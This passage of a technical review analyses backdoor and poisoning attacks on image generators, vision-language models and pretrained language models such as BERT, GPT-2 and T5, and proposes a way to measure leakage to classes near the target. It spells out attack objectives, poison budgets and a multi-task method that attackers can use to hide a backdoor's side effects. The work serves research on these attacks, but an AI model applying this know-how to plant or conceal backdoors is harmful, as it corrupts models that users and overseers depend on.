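In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) describe a poisoning attack that needs no trigger. It makes a model draw the wrong thing whenever a prompt contains a particular ordinary word, for example a cat when the prompt mentions a dog. They propose it as a way for artists to discourage companies from training on their work without permission.

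The crude way to do this is to caption pictures of cats as dogs. That took up to 1,000 mislabelled pictures per concept, and a check of captions against pictures caught 89% of them. Nightshade starts instead with a real photo of a dog, x, and makes a change δ that people would hardly notice. It chooses δ to reduce

$$D\big(F(x+\delta),\, F(x^{a})\big)$$

where F extracts the features that the model works with, xᵃ is a generated picture of a cat, and D is the distance between the two sets of features. People still see a dog that matches its caption, but the model receives the features of a cat and learns to connect them with the word "dog".

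About 100 of these poisoned photos are enough to make most pictures of dogs come out wrong. Shan and colleagues attribute this to how few training pictures each concept has. About 0.1% of the pictures in a large web dataset come with the word "dog". In most of the tests, an existing model was trained further on 100,000 new pictures. At that rate, roughly 100 of them would be ordinary dogs, about as many as the poisoned photos.

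To measure the damage, the team had each poisoned model generate 1,000 pictures of a concept and used CLIP to classify them into 91 objects or 30 art styles. A picture counted as a success for the attack if CLIP gave it any label other than the concept requested. With clean models, this happened for less than 8% of pictures.

They then asked for concepts that they hadn't attacked. The next table gives the results for Stable Diffusion XL, grouped by the distance between each concept's text embedding and that of the attacked concept. (The team treats concepts less than 4.8 apart as related, based on distances between synonyms.)

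| Distance from the attacked concept | Average number of concepts | Wrong pictures, 100 poisoned photos | 200 photos | 300 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Concepts within a distance of 3 from the attacked concept were damaged almost as much as the attacked concept itself. Beyond 9, the error rate was no worse than a clean model's. Concepts between 3 and 9 are easy to overlook because each was damaged less, but there are more of them. With 200 poisoned photos, the concepts between 6 and 9 would account for just over half of the extra wrong pictures outside the attacked concept, assuming that 5% is ordinary error and that users ask for every concept equally often.

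The paper doesn't report a clean error rate for each group, so some of the wrong pictures near the attacked concept could be ordinary mistakes. It's also unclear how the team scored a picture of a husky, since "husky" isn't among the 91 objects. Neither problem could plausibly explain a drop from 94% to 5%.

Leakage sends inputs to classes similar to the attacker's chosen answer, as happened with the false positives in the Rottweiler experiment, whereas Nightshade's bleed-through spreads damage to words similar to the one under attack. If "husky" produces a cat after an attack on "dog", the attack has spread to another prompt. The equivalent of the Rottweiler experiment's false Dobermans would be a prompt for a dog that produces a lynx instead of a cat. The success rates can't show whether this happens, because any label except "dog" counts as a success.

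Distance between text embeddings doesn't capture every relationship between concepts. An attack on "fantasy art" also damaged pictures for "a dragon", which is far from it in the embedding space, and for the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. In a larger test, the researchers attacked art styles and then asked for paintings by 195 artists known for those styles, without naming the style. With 200 poisoned samples per style, 91% to 96% of the pictures were wrong, depending on the model.

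The choice of captions also affects how far the damage spreads. With 100 poisoned samples, drawing captions from the whole area around a concept raised the error rate from 22% to 32% for concepts at distances of 6 to 9. The rate for the attacked concept hardly changed.

### Where Nightshade does its damage

Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that training an image generator normally leaves the text encoder fixed. They place the damage in cross-attention, which connects words with regions of the picture. The attack therefore doesn't move the embedding of "husky", which stays close to that of "dog". When the generator learns to draw something for one embedding, it will probably draw the same thing for others close to it.

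In a test by Ding and colleagues, an attack that turned "fish" into bicycles left a picture of a bird intact. They conclude that a lightly poisoned model still draws unpoisoned concepts correctly. In the Nightshade results, this holds for distant concepts but not for close ones. The bird test involved only one picture, and a fish and a bird may be far enough apart for the bird to escape damage.

Damage can reach unrelated concepts when attackers target many words at once. Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in one model, and its average score for how well images match their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24, close to the 0.20 scored by a model that outputs random noise. Even images of "seashell", a concept far from most others, were noticeably worse, so similarity to a poisoned concept no longer explains which concepts are damaged.

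### A backdoor in the text encoder

Chen and Zhu mainly study an attack that has a trigger and does change the text encoder. It comes from Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, who start with two copies of CLIP's text encoder. The original, E, stays fixed while training adjusts the copy, Ẽ, to reduce

$$-\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w \in X'} s\big(E(w),\, \tilde{E}(w)\big)\;-\;\frac{\beta}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} s\big(E(y_t),\, \tilde{E}(v \oplus t)\big)$$

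Here s is cosine similarity, and X′ and X are batches of ordinary captions. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary captions close to their original values, like the utility loss in BadEncoder. The second term, weighted by β, pushes the embedding of any caption v containing the trigger t toward the clean encoder's embedding of another text, yₜ. For a style attack, yₜ is v with a phrase such as "black-and-white photo" in place of the word containing the trigger.

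The first term protects only the kinds of captions that appear in the training batches. Few captions are likely to mention a black-and-white photo, so the encoder can probably change its handling of that phrase with little penalty. The term would protect common phrases such as "a photo of" much better.

Chen and Zhu measured the change by giving the clean and backdoored encoders the same trigger-free prompts. Their semantic drift score for a prompt x is

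$$\mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big)$$

where the two functions give the prompt's embedding in each encoder. The score is 0 if the embedding still points in the same direction and 1 if the two are at right angles.

The nearby prompts for each style attack combined 20 subjects, such as "a woman" and "a lake", with six phrases close to the target, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". The 120 control prompts used the same subjects with neutral phrases. For an attack whose target was "dog", the nearby prompts were about puppies, huskies and other dogs.

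| Target of the backdoor | Average drift near the target, as a multiple of the controls | Approximate multiple as an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white photo | 9.43 | 3.1 |
| Blurry photo | 3.17 | 1.8 |
| Dog | 1.50 | 1.2 |

The last column converts the score, which is one minus the cosine, to an angle. For small angles, the score is about half the square of the angle, so a prompt that turns three times as far gets about nine times the score. The black-and-white result is still large when measured as an angle, but the difference for dogs is only about a fifth.

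The choice of controls may exaggerate the style results. A neutral phrase such as "studio photo" is further from the target than "grayscale photo", but it also specifies almost no style. If the attack makes the encoder worse at every unusual style, the same gap between the two prompts would appear. Testing prompts for watercolours or oil paintings would show whether the damage depends on closeness to the target.

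### When the drift shows in the picture

To test whether the change in the embedding affected the pictures users get, Chen and Zhu generated pictures from both models with the same random starting points and used a clean copy of CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt. With the black-and-white backdoor, scores for nearby prompts fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third, while scores for the controls barely changed. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

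With the dog backdoor, there was no significant difference between dog prompts and controls (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that the worst cases still show targeted damage. At the 5th percentile, where only 5% of prompts did worse, scores fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for controls. But at the 1st percentile, the controls did slightly worse, falling by 0.042 against 0.041. This is weak support for the claim, which matters here because "dog" is much more like the targets of classifier backdoors than a photographic style is.

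The usual tests would probably miss even the black-and-white damage, because they average scores over thousands of captions, few of which relate to the target. If the score fell by 0.10 on 1% of captions and stayed the same on the rest, the average would fall by only 0.001.

Another attack leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and adds the backdoor by adjusting the embedding of a single placeholder word. With this attack, the scores for black-and-white prompts and controls largely overlapped. This is close to what one would expect, since a prompt without the placeholder passes through the same encoder as before. Still, the result suggests that the drift in the other attacks comes from retraining the encoder, and that a backdoor can exist without that retraining.

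Chen and Zhu also applied their measures to a version of Nightshade that made "dog" prompts produce cats, treating "dog" as the trigger and "cat" as the target. Cat prompts drifted more than the controls, and their pictures matched the prompts less well. So the damage may spread around the target as well as the trigger. But this version differed from the original Nightshade and used 100 mislabelled pet photos. Its text encoder must also have changed for the drift score to be above zero, whereas Ding and colleagues describe that encoder as fixed.

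### A target that stays put while its surroundings move

In Chen and Zhu's explanation, the attack has to make the encoder move triggered prompts to the target while leaving clean embeddings where they were. They argue that the target itself therefore hardly moves, and that most of the distortion falls on the prompts around it.

Let Δf(x) be the vector from a prompt's clean embedding to its backdoored one. For a prompt that differs slightly from the target prompt x₀, they write

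$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J_\Delta(x_0)\,\delta$$

Here δ is the small difference between the prompts, and the matrix J describes how quickly the shift changes as one moves away from the target. If the target barely moves, the first term is small, but nearby prompts can still shift, mostly because of the second term.

They test this with a measure of local sensitivity. For a prompt x₀ and M small variations on it, the measure is

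$$g(x_0)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\lVert \Delta f(x_i)-\Delta f(x_0)\rVert}{\lVert f_{\text{clean}}(x_i)-f_{\text{clean}}(x_0)\rVert+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that two prompts start 0.5 apart, and that the attack moves one by 0.1 and the other by 0.4 in the same direction. The shifts differ by 0.3, so g is 0.6. If both had moved by 0.4, g would be 0, even though both might have high drift scores. So the drift score shows how far a prompt has turned, while g shows whether the attack has changed its position relative to similar prompts.

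The low-rank measure checks whether these differences follow a few common directions. It stacks the vectors Δf(xᵢ) − Δf(x₀) into a matrix, whose singular values s₁, s₂ and so on give the size of the variation along each independent direction, from largest to smallest. The share that the top k directions explain is

$$\mathrm{EVR@}k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, their squares sum to 22, and the top two directions account for 20 of that, or 91%. With four equal values, they would account for 50%. A high percentage means that the attack shifts similar prompts along the same few directions.

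Both measures were higher around black-and-white prompts than around controls, which supports the idea of a local distortion with a few main directions, but they don't show whether the target stays in place. The cat picture described earlier came out in colour even though its prompt named the target style, which is a problem for that part of the explanation. The drift scores group such prompts with "grayscale" and "monochrome". Separate scores for the exact phrase and its synonyms would show whether the target moved less.

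### Lorikeets and other birds

Chen and Zhu's test on an image encoder offers some evidence about the target itself. They used Noisy Alignment, a data-poisoning attack, on a MoCo v2 encoder with ImageNet-100, the same type of encoder and dataset as in most of the Rottweiler tests. The target was the lorikeet, a small parrot. They compared how the representations of clean photos of lorikeets, other birds and unrelated things changed between a clean and a poisoned encoder.

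Other birds drifted slightly more than lorikeets did, and both drifted more than unrelated photos. One would expect this order if the target stays nearly fixed and its surroundings move. In a plot of the poisoned encoder's embeddings, the other birds are also squeezed into a narrow band that points towards the target.

The comparison with unrelated photos may be unfair, however. Two encoders trained separately can arrange pictures in much the same way but have differently rotated coordinates. The team corrected for this by rotating one set of embeddings to match the other on the unrelated photos. If they then measured drift on those same photos, the rotation itself would have lowered the score. A fairer test would use half of the unrelated photos to find the rotation and the other half to measure drift. Comparing two clean encoders would also show how much bird embeddings drift without an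 attack. Neither problem affects how lorikeets rank against other birds in drift.

If poisoning does pull other birds towards lorikeets, it could make leakage worse. In the earlier example with three classes, moving the similar class closer to the target more than doubled that class's share of triggered pictures, and a poisoned encoder might also bring classes closer together. This is only an inference, because Chen and Zhu don't report which labels a classifier gave to the birds, with or without the trigger.

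Their explanation is even less informative about where triggered inputs land. In the tests on text encoders, prompts with the trigger had the highest drift scores of all, but a working backdoor should have this effect, because the score compares a triggered prompt with its own old embedding. The score would be just as high if a prompt meant to become black-and-white had landed on "sepia". Finding leakage would require comparing triggered prompts with the embeddings of the target and of similar styles.

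Chen and Zhu also argue that disabling the trigger won't repair the drift. One defence, T2IShield, edits the model so that the trigger has no more effect than an empty prompt. This edit should change almost nothing for prompts without the trigger, so their distorted embeddings remain. The reasoning is sound for such a narrow edit, but Chen and Zhu give no measurements from before and after the defence.

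### Removing the features of a cat

Vision-language models take a picture and write about it. Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, made such models stop recognising cats. They added a layer that describes a picture using 100 simple features, such as "pointed ears" and "soft fur", and uses them to predict the words of the caption. They found the 20 features that contributed most to the word "cat", trained the model to suppress them, and then removed the layer.

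The captions in this last stage of training never mentioned cats, yet the attacked model can give an ordinary photo of a cat a wrong caption without a trigger. Shen and colleagues counted a success whenever a clean model's caption included "cat" and the attacked model's didn't. For one model, LLaVA, the success rate was 34.1%, 70.5% or 98.9%, depending on which of three datasets they used for training.

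A missing word can mean several things, so the team had a language model sort the successful cases. "Substitution" means the caption names something else, such as a dog, "synonym" means it uses a word such as "kitten", and "disappearance" means it leaves the animal out. The rates imply 176 test pictures.

| Training data | "Cat" missing | Substitution | Synonym | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
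| Flickr8k | 60 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Flickr30k | 124 | 107 | 0 | 17 |
| COCO | 174 | 126 | 26 | 22 |

A model that writes "kitten" has still recognised the cat. If captions with synonyms don't count as successes, the attack on the COCO model worked on 148 pictures, and its success rate falls from 98.9% to 84%. Excluding synonyms affects the results even more for the older attacks that the team adapted for comparison. One based on BadNets removed "cat" from 49 captions, but 33 of those used a synonym and only two named something else.

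Shen and colleagues don't count which words replaced "cat". In their examples from other attacks, "man" replaces "woman", and "dog" replaces both "zebra" and "giraffe". These look like confusions between similar things, but "dog" may simply be the animal that those models name most often. They were trained on Flickr8k, where dogs are unusually common, and a horse would be a closer match for a zebra.

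They also tested the effect of the cat attack on eight other words that didn't appear in the backdoor training data.

| Word | Success rate, clean model | Success rate, attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Balcony | 20% | 20% |
| Candle | 47% | 54% |
| Dragonfly | 0% | 0% |
| Knife | 46% | 50.2% |
| Mouse | 20% | 80% |
| Mug | 25% | 25% |
| Teddy | 52% | 97% |

Shen and colleagues interpret the increases for "mouse" and "teddy" to mean that the model is more likely to use those words, and suggest that both are associated with cats. But the table reports attack success rates, which elsewhere in the paper measure how often a word goes missing. On that reading, the attack made the model omit these words more often.

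The second reading seems more likely, because a clean model could easily leave "bus" out of 7.4% of its captions for pictures of buses but would be unlikely to mention the bus in only 7.4% of them. The method also gives a reason for the damage, since a model that can't use "soft fur" or "pointed ears" should have trouble with teddy bears too.

The result for "mouse" is harder to interpret. The paper doesn't give the number of pictures, so rates of 20% and 80% could mean one and four pictures out of five. If the pictures came from COCO, as the cat pictures did, many of the mice may be computer mice, which have neither fur nor pointed ears. The clearest sign of damage to a similar concept is therefore the result for "teddy", although the direction of that effect, but not its size, is uncertain.

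### Leakage and drift in the same model

None of these results is leakage, because none shows where triggered inputs end up. Chen and Zhu measured neighbourhood drift, using prompts and photos without the trigger. Nightshade's bleed-through is similar, but it damages concepts close to the attacked word. The cat attack has no chosen answer, so its substitutions can't be near misses for one. If the second reading of its table is right, the loss of "teddy" is also a kind of drift.

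None of these papers measures both leakage and drift in the same model. The lorikeet encoder would be a good place to try, because a single classifier built on it could be tested for drift with clean photos of other birds and for leakage with triggered photos of unrelated things. If the species that drifted furthest towards lorikeets also received the most triggered photos, the two effects would probably have a common cause.

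## Language models whose new task lacks the target class

When someone reuses a backdoored language model for a different task, the target class is often no longer one of the labels the model can give, as it was in nearly all of the attacks so far. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor for one text-classification task, moved the model to an unrelated task and recorded which labels it gave to texts containing the trigger.

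### From one task to another

The experiments used BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5, pretrained language models with 110 to 220 million parameters. The attacker first trains the model on IMDb film reviews, labelled positive or negative, or on AG News, whose articles fall under World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. In 1% of the training texts, the attacker has replaced the first word with a trigger ("Trump", "Bolshevik" or "Twitter") and changed the label to the target. This training adjusts the whole model, including a final layer that picks the label. The attacker then removes that layer and publishes the rest.

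A user adds a new final layer for their own task and trains only that layer, on clean texts. To see what the trigger did, the team ran the user's test texts through the finished model twice, once unchanged and once with the trigger replacing the first word.

On the attacker's own task, the success rate was above 99% in every case, and accuracy on clean texts stayed above 90%. The new tasks included CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and a gender task with the labels male, female and neutral. In DBPedia, the most useful task here, the model sorts short descriptions into 14 categories, such as companies, villages and films.

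### Working through one row

Zhang and colleagues compare how often the model gives each label with and without the trigger. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

P(x) is the share of triggered texts that get label x, and Q(x) is the share of unchanged texts that do. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical.

When BERT had "Bolshevik" as its trigger and Sci/Tech as its target, it labelled 15.25% of the unchanged DBPedia descriptions as Animal, and 99.95% once the trigger was added. Animal contributes 0.9995 × ln(0.9995/0.1525), or 1.879, to the sum, and the other classes bring the total down to the 1.8762 in the paper.

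When every triggered text gets the same label, the divergence reduces to ln(1/Q), where Q is the share of unchanged texts with that label. BERT labeled every text containing the trigger "Bolshevik" as Athlete when the target was Sports, and as Office Holder when the target was World. The divergences were 2.51 and 1.59, because 8.09% of the unchanged texts were labeled Athlete and 20.41% Office Holder. We can tell from the divergence that the trigger changed the labels, but not whether the new label resembles the target.

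Both sets of shares come from the same backdoored model, and there is no untampered model for comparison. The missing comparison hardly matters for a result like 99.95%, because one odd first word wouldn't make a working classifier label nearly every company and film as an animal.

The labels on unchanged texts are a bigger problem. The DBPedia test has 1,000 texts in each of 14 classes, so a perfect classifier would give each label 7.1% of the time. The BERT model backdoored for World gave Artist 0.01% of the time and Written Work 0.00%, so it misclassified almost every artist and book even without a trigger. Training the whole model on four news topics had probably erased distinctions that the new layer needed. Training on those topics without a backdoor might well do the same, so this isn't good evidence of neighbourhood drift.

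### Close in meaning, close in the model, or arbitrary

The next table gives a selection of DBPedia results for backdoors that the team planted with AG News.

| Model | Trigger | Missing target | Most common label with the trigger | Share with the trigger | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Bolshevik | Sci/Tech | Animal | 99.95% | 15.25% |
| BERT | Trump | Business | Company | 100.00% | 10.82% |
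| BERT | Trump | Sports | Athlete | 99.99% | 7.98% |
| BERT | Trump | World | Office Holder | 99.94% | 9.54% |
| BART | Bolshevik | Sci/Tech | Animal | 86.03% | 11.88% |
| BART | Bolshevik | Business | Plant | 99.99% | 6.60% |
| GPT-2 | Bolshevik | Sci/Tech | Written Work | 99.73% | 6.64% |
| GPT-2 | Trump | Sci/Tech | Written Work | 48.18% | 6.88% |
| T5 | Bolshevik | World | Village | 99.99% | 12.32% |
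| T5 | Trump | World | Office Holder | 99.96% | 7.98% |

Zhang and colleagues consider whether similar meanings explain these results. They accept that Business is related to Company and Sports to Athlete, but they see no similarity between World and Office Holder or between Sci/Tech and Animal, so they rule out similar meaning as the root cause.

Their judgement on World seems too strict, since a lot of world news is about presidents and ministers. But judging pairs after seeing the results is risky, because one can find a link between almost any two labels. Village could also match World, since both involve places. T5 chose Village with one trigger and Office Holder with the other, so the meaning of the missing target can't alone have determined the choice.

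Other rows are harder to explain by similarity in meaning. With Business as the target, BART classified the texts as Plant, although Company was available. DBPedia's Plant class covers botanical plants, so a link between business and factories doesn't explain this. GPT-2 also didn't choose Company when the trigger was "Trump" and the target was Business. With the same trigger and Sci/Tech as the target, it split the texts among Written Work, Company and Album.

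*Backdoor Complications* (2026), a later paper on the same effect that covers three models and 15 datasets, describes triggered outputs as collapsing "into arbitrary classes". That is too strong if "arbitrary" means random. Zhang and colleagues planted eight backdoors targeting World, using two triggers in each of four models, and seven of them sent at least 99.6% of DBPedia texts to Office Holder. If each backdoor had been assigned one of the 14 classes at random, seven or more would have shared a class about once in a million tries. Animal was also the most common label for at least five of the eight Sci/Tech backdoors.

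Closeness inside the model would explain more of the rows than closeness in meaning. The attacker trained the model to separate four news topics, and the trigger moves a text to the region where the model represents Sci/Tech articles. DBPedia's descriptions of species, with their Latin names and habitats, probably read more like science news than like sport or business, so many of them may be in that region too. The user's new layer learns to label the region Animal and gives that label to anything the trigger moves there.

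Words with different meanings can have similar representations in a language model. *BadPre* (2021) describes an earlier attack designed to disrupt whatever task a user chooses. One version used antonyms in training, and the backdoor didn't carry over to later tasks. The paper's hypothesis is that a word and its opposite fit the same contexts. If so, the model could represent "good" and "bad" similarly.

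One could test this account by running ordinary DBPedia texts through the news layer that the attacker normally throws away and seeing which class gets the highest Sci/Tech scores. If the account is right, that class should be Animal in BERT and T5, but Written Work in GPT-2. BART's Plant result would still be a problem, because a news classifier seems unlikely to give texts about plants higher Business scores than texts about companies.

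For that row, the triggered texts may have formed a group far from all ordinary texts, in a region where the new layer had never learned which label to give. Zhang and colleagues plotted BERT's embeddings for three tasks, and the triggered texts were clearly separate from the clean ones. Poisoned pictures form a similar separate cluster in supervised image models, and these language models also learned their backdoors from labels. A separate group would explain why one class often gets nearly all the triggered texts, since a tight group is likely to fall entirely on one side of each boundary. However, these plots distort distances, as the earlier t-SNE plot of Rottweilers does.

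### Opposite targets, and no target at all

The film-review backdoors are another check on whether meaning decides the result. Their targets, Positive and Negative, are opposites, so if meaning did decide it, they should rarely lead to the same class. In BERT with "Trump" as the trigger, the CoLA results fit this well, since Positive led mostly to "acceptable" and Negative mostly to "unacceptable". On the gender task, however, both targets led mostly to "female", and Zhang and colleagues report nearly equal divergences of 0.97 and 0.92.

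On DBPedia, the same two backdoors sent 80.84% of texts to Album and 99.88% to Animal, respectively. Neither label expresses praise or criticism. But a model trained on film reviews could still score descriptions of albums as more positive than descriptions of animals, so each label may be close to its backdoor's original target inside the model.

Sometimes the trigger has almost no effect on the new task. BART's three backdoors for Positive worked at least 99.46% of the time on film reviews, but their divergences on DBPedia were only 0.03, 0.07 and 0.23, compared with 1.50 to 2.39 for the three Negative backdoors. The simplest explanation is that most triggered texts kept their original labels, though texts could have swapped labels without changing the totals. One possible reason is that BART already places neutral encyclopaedia entries near positive reviews, so moving them in that direction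 changes few labels.

Triggered inputs can also mostly get the same label when the attacker never had a target, which similarity to a target can't explain. Zhang and colleagues gave triggered news articles random wrong labels in training. The resulting model had 92.2% accuracy on clean articles and 2.1% on triggered ones. After they moved the model to film reviews, it gave 99.3% of triggered reviews the same label, compared with 51.8% of unchanged ones.

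*BadPre* may have produced the same kind of collapse. On CoLA, its trigger reduced the Matthews correlation, a score for two-class predictions, to zero. A model scores zero when its predictions are unrelated to the right answers and, by convention, when it gives every sentence the same label, so the score doesn't show which happened.

### What changes from images to text

In the Rottweiler experiment, the model could assign triggered inputs to the target class or to any of many similar breeds. The language models' new task had no target class, and they usually gave almost all triggered inputs the same label.

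The difference in results can't be attributed to the missing target class alone, because the experiments also differ in other ways. The Rottweiler encoder was trained without labels, and its classifier had far more classes. Li and colleagues also left the target class, "truck", out of an image classifier's labels, but similar classes such as "bus" remained. DBPedia has obviously similar classes for Business and Sports, but not for Sci/Tech.

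Only some of the language-model evidence can count as mistaken-target leakage. BERT's shift of texts from Business to Company is a reasonable case if the nearest remaining class counts as similar, but BART's shift from Business to Plant is not, even though its divergence is higher (2.72, compared with 2.22 for BERT).

Zhang and colleagues also backdoored an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and moved it to photos of house numbers, whose labels are unrelated to CIFAR-10's. The trigger raised the share of predictions that were nines from 4.21% to 42.88%, while ones, threes and sevens each received between 14% and 15.5%. No digit is similar to a truck or a frog, so this too is damage without leakage. The predictions were less concentrated than in most of the language models, so a missing target doesn't always concentrate predictions in one class.

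### How an attacker can hide the effect

A model that labels everything as an animal once the word "Bolshevik" appears would make users suspicious. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a way to reduce the side effect, but the attacker has to apply it and the backdoor stays in place. While planting the backdoor, the attacker also trains the model on several other tasks. In the texts for those tasks, the attacker puts the trigger in place of the first word but keeps the correct labels, so the model learns to respond to the trigger only in the backdoored task. The combined loss is

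$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_b+\frac{1-\alpha}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathcal{L}_c$$

The first term is the loss on the backdoored task, and the second is the average loss on the set C of other tasks. The team used four other tasks and set α to 0.4. They also raised the share of poisoned texts from 1% to 10%, because in one test the attack succeeded only about half the time with 3% poisoned.

They then tested the models on ten tasks not used in this training. For film-review backdoors with "Trump" as the trigger, the divergence rose in only one of 80 comparisons. When the models sorted online shopping texts and the target was Negative, the divergence fell from 0.9641 to 0.0010 in BERT and from 1.8326 to 0.0009 in T5. The attack still succeeded at least 99.54% of the time on film reviews, although GPT-2 lost up to 4.4 points of accuracy on clean ones.

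The method was less reliable for backdoors planted with AG News. With "Trump" as the trigger, the divergence rose in six of 160 comparisons and stayed high in some others. For T5 with Sports as the target, it fell only from 1.72 to 1.16 on a task about disaster tweets. Results were also mixed for two larger models, OPT-1.3B and TinyLlama-1.1B. The divergence fell from 0.63 to 0.02 for OPT on the disaster tweets, but only from 0.30 to 0.26 for TinyLlama on hate speech. *Backdoor Complications* also trains on extra tasks to suppress the effect and reports near-perfect attack success.

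A low divergence can mean that the model barely distinguishes between classes, which leaves little for a trigger to change. When Zhang and colleagues applied RECIPE, a method for removing backdoors, the divergence on film reviews fell from 0.6039 to 0.0028, but accuracy on the news task fell from 92.07% to 26.53%. Guessing among the four news topics would give 25%.

They also checked whether the attack survived their own method when the user's task resembled the original one. They moved models backdoored on AG News to BBC News, which has its own labels for business, sport and technology. With "Trump" as the trigger, the attack on BART succeeded 94.69% of the time when the target was Sci/Tech, but only 30.94% when it was Sports. The paper doesn't report which labels the other 69% of triggered articles received in the Sports case, or what the success rate would have been without the extra training.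 Those articles would be a good place to look for leakage in a language model, because the new task included both the target class and other news topics.

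## How to measure the mistaken-target rate

Looking for leakage in those news articles would require counting how many the backdoored model assigned to each of the other topics, then making the same count for a model without the backdoor. Papers rarely report either count. None of the experiments described so far yields a mistaken-target rate, so the following procedure is a proposal that combines checks different papers have used separately.

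1. Choose a target and a trigger, and fix the near-class group before running the attack.
2. Train a clean encoder and a backdoored one in the same way, and fit a downstream classifier on each with the same labelled data.
3. Put the trigger on test inputs whose true class is neither the target nor in the group.
4. Count how many of these inputs each model assigns to the target and to the group.
5. Subtract the clean model's rates from the backdoored model's, then repeat the test with the controls described later.

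### Choosing the near-class group

One way to choose which classes count as similar is to use WordNet, the hierarchy of meanings that Saha and colleagues used for their ten cats. The distance between two classes is the number of links on the shortest path between them. Calculating it requires no model, and everyone gets the same answer. But WordNet groups things by meaning rather than appearance. It lists Rottweilers under shepherd dogs, so a collie is closer to a Rottweiler than a Doberman is, although Dobermans have the same black and tan coat. It can also be hard to decide where a group should end. WordNet's "working dogs" group would include three of the four other breeds in the Rottweiler result but leave out the Staffordshire bullterrier, which WordNet puts with the hunting dogs.

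A second way is to ask which classes are close together in a clean encoder. Averaging the embeddings of a class's clean photos gives its centre, μ. The similarity between class c and target t is then

$$s(c,t)=\cos\big(\mu_c-\bar{\mu},\;\mu_t-\bar{\mu}\big)$$

where μ̄ is the average of all the centres. Subtracting μ̄ removes whatever all the photos have in common, which could otherwise make every pair of classes look similar. The group is the k classes with the highest similarity. It's important to use a clean encoder here, because poisoning may itself move the target's neighbours, as the lorikeet test suggested.

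The third way to pick a group is to use a clean classifier's mistakes. If the classifier often labels photos of Rottweilers as Dobermans, the boundary between the two must be close. This method comes nearest to what matters in practice, but it has few mistakes to work with. ImageNet-1k has 50 validation photos per class, so a classifier that gets 90% of the Rottweilers right makes only five mistakes on them.

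For an encoder, distance between class centres seems the best main way to choose the similar classes, since the geometric explanation predicts leakage into the classes whose centres are closest to the target's. WordNet is a useful check because it doesn't depend on any encoder. If both groups show leakage, the result doesn't depend on one definition of "similar". The group's size also has to be fixed in advance, because larger groups receive more predictions regardless of the trigger. Reporting results for 5, 10 and 20 classes would show how much the size affects the measured rate.

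Choosing the group of similar classes after seeing the attack's results makes the argument circular. Suppose a trigger scatters 4,000 photos at random over 999 wrong classes. Any five classes chosen in advance would get about 20 photos in total, while the five classes with the most photos would have about 54. Calling those five "similar to the target" would make random errors look like leakage.

It's usually easy to think of a connection after seeing the results. The link that Shen and colleagues saw between cats and the words "mouse" and "teddy" would be more convincing if they had picked those two words before testing all eight. Researchers can still test a pattern they noticed afterwards, such as the dog breeds in the Rottweiler experiment, by predicting that it will recur in a newly trained encoder.

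### Which inputs to test

*BITE* (2022), which describes an attack on text classifiers, calculates the ASR only from inputs whose true label isn't the target. The mistaken-target rate must exclude inputs whose true label is either the target or one of the similar classes. If the target is Rottweiler and the group has ten similar breeds, excluding all eleven breeds removes 550 of ImageNet-1k's 50,000 validation photos.

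The test still includes about a hundred other dog breeds, and almost any patch might make the model assign some of those photos to the wrong breed. A stricter version excludes all photos of dogs. If the model then classifies a laptop as a Doberman, ordinary confusion between breeds can't explain the error.

### The two rates

Let T be the set of test inputs, e the trigger, t the target and G the near-class group, and let ŷ be the label that the model assigns. The target-hit rate H and the mistaken-target rate M are

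$$H=\frac{\big|\{x\in T:\hat{y}(x\oplus e)=t\}\big|}{|T|},\qquad M=\frac{\big|\{x\in T:\hat{y}(x\oplus e)\in G\}\big|}{|T|}$$

H₀ and M₀ are the same two rates measured on the clean encoder, with the same trigger and inputs. Subtracting them removes the mistakes the trigger would have caused without a backdoor, including those due to natural triggers.

In earlier work on text, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind the cat attack, also subtract a clean model's success rate from the backdoored model's. Some of their BERT results in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* show how much the clean model can matter.

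| Trigger and task | Success rate, clean model | Success rate, backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets attack, film reviews | 8.92% | 100% | 91.1 points |
| Unusual sentence structure, film reviews | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.7 points |
| Poetic style, film reviews | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.9 points |
| Poetic style, hate speech | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.5 points |

In the last row, the backdoor contributed almost nothing to a success rate of 90%. The team gives two reasons for such high rates in clean models. Rewriting a sentence as poetry can produce text unlike anything in the training data, and it can change the meaning so that the "wrong" label becomes correct. Their formula takes the absolute value of the difference. For leakage, it's better to keep the sign, because a trigger can also make the model predict a class less often.

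The leakage share is the part of the backdoor's effect that went to the similar classes instead of the target:

$$L=\frac{M-M_0}{(M-M_0)+(H-H_0)}$$

Here is an invented example with 10,000 triggered images.

| Predicted class | Backdoored model | Clean model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 6,000 (60%) | 20 (0.2%) | 59.8 points |
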